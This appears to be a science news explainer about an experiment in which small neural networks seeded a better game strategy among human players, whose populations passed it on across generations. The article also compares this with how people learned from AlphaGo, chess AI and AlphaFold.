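The 1,155 participants played a game on a network of 12 linked points. They made ten moves, each along a link that won or lost points. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. The links worth 400 points could be reached only after at least three moves that each lost 50. A player who accepted those losses could then make seven 400-point moves and finish with 2,650, but people dislike taking losses and seldom look that far ahead.

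The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were small neural networks that had learned the game by trial and error. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, watched that player's moves, and then tried the same game networks. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which. No one met the same game network twice, so copying a particular route didn't help.

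None of the 195 people in the first generation discovered the better strategy. In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 found it, and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations that had included machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. People in every later generation used the strategy in nine of these populations, and it died out in the other six. Between 30% and 50% of players in each later generation could describe it in writing, which means many understood the idea and were not just copying moves.

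The benefit faded somewhat. Players in the populations that had started with machines scored about 405 points more than the others in the first generation of learners, and about 229 more in the last. Some of that decline may be due to chance, because the later estimate is uncertain. The players also learned only by watching, and a written rule should lose less as it is passed on.

Brinkmann and colleagues chose the game's difficulty carefully because, in pilot studies, people found easy strategies without help and could not learn or pass on strategies that needed a long, exact series of moves. Manioc processing is closer to those long strategies, but people learn it over years in their own families, while the experiment took each participant about 14 minutes. In a computer simulation, having machines in the first generation made no lasting difference when learners chose someone at random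 to copy, which suggests that a machine's discovery survives only if learners copy the best performers.

Outside the laboratory, people have become better at Go since the program AlphaGo showed them new ways to play, and chess grandmasters have applied ideas from an AI system after seeing a few examples. But Brinkmann and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has not yet given biologists new intuitions. Biologists can record and test one predicted shape, but they have to go back to the program for the next protein.

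Go players and the participants in the experiment could also see quickly who was winning. Doctors choosing between two dosing rules in the first year of a thirty-year trial would have no such feedback.
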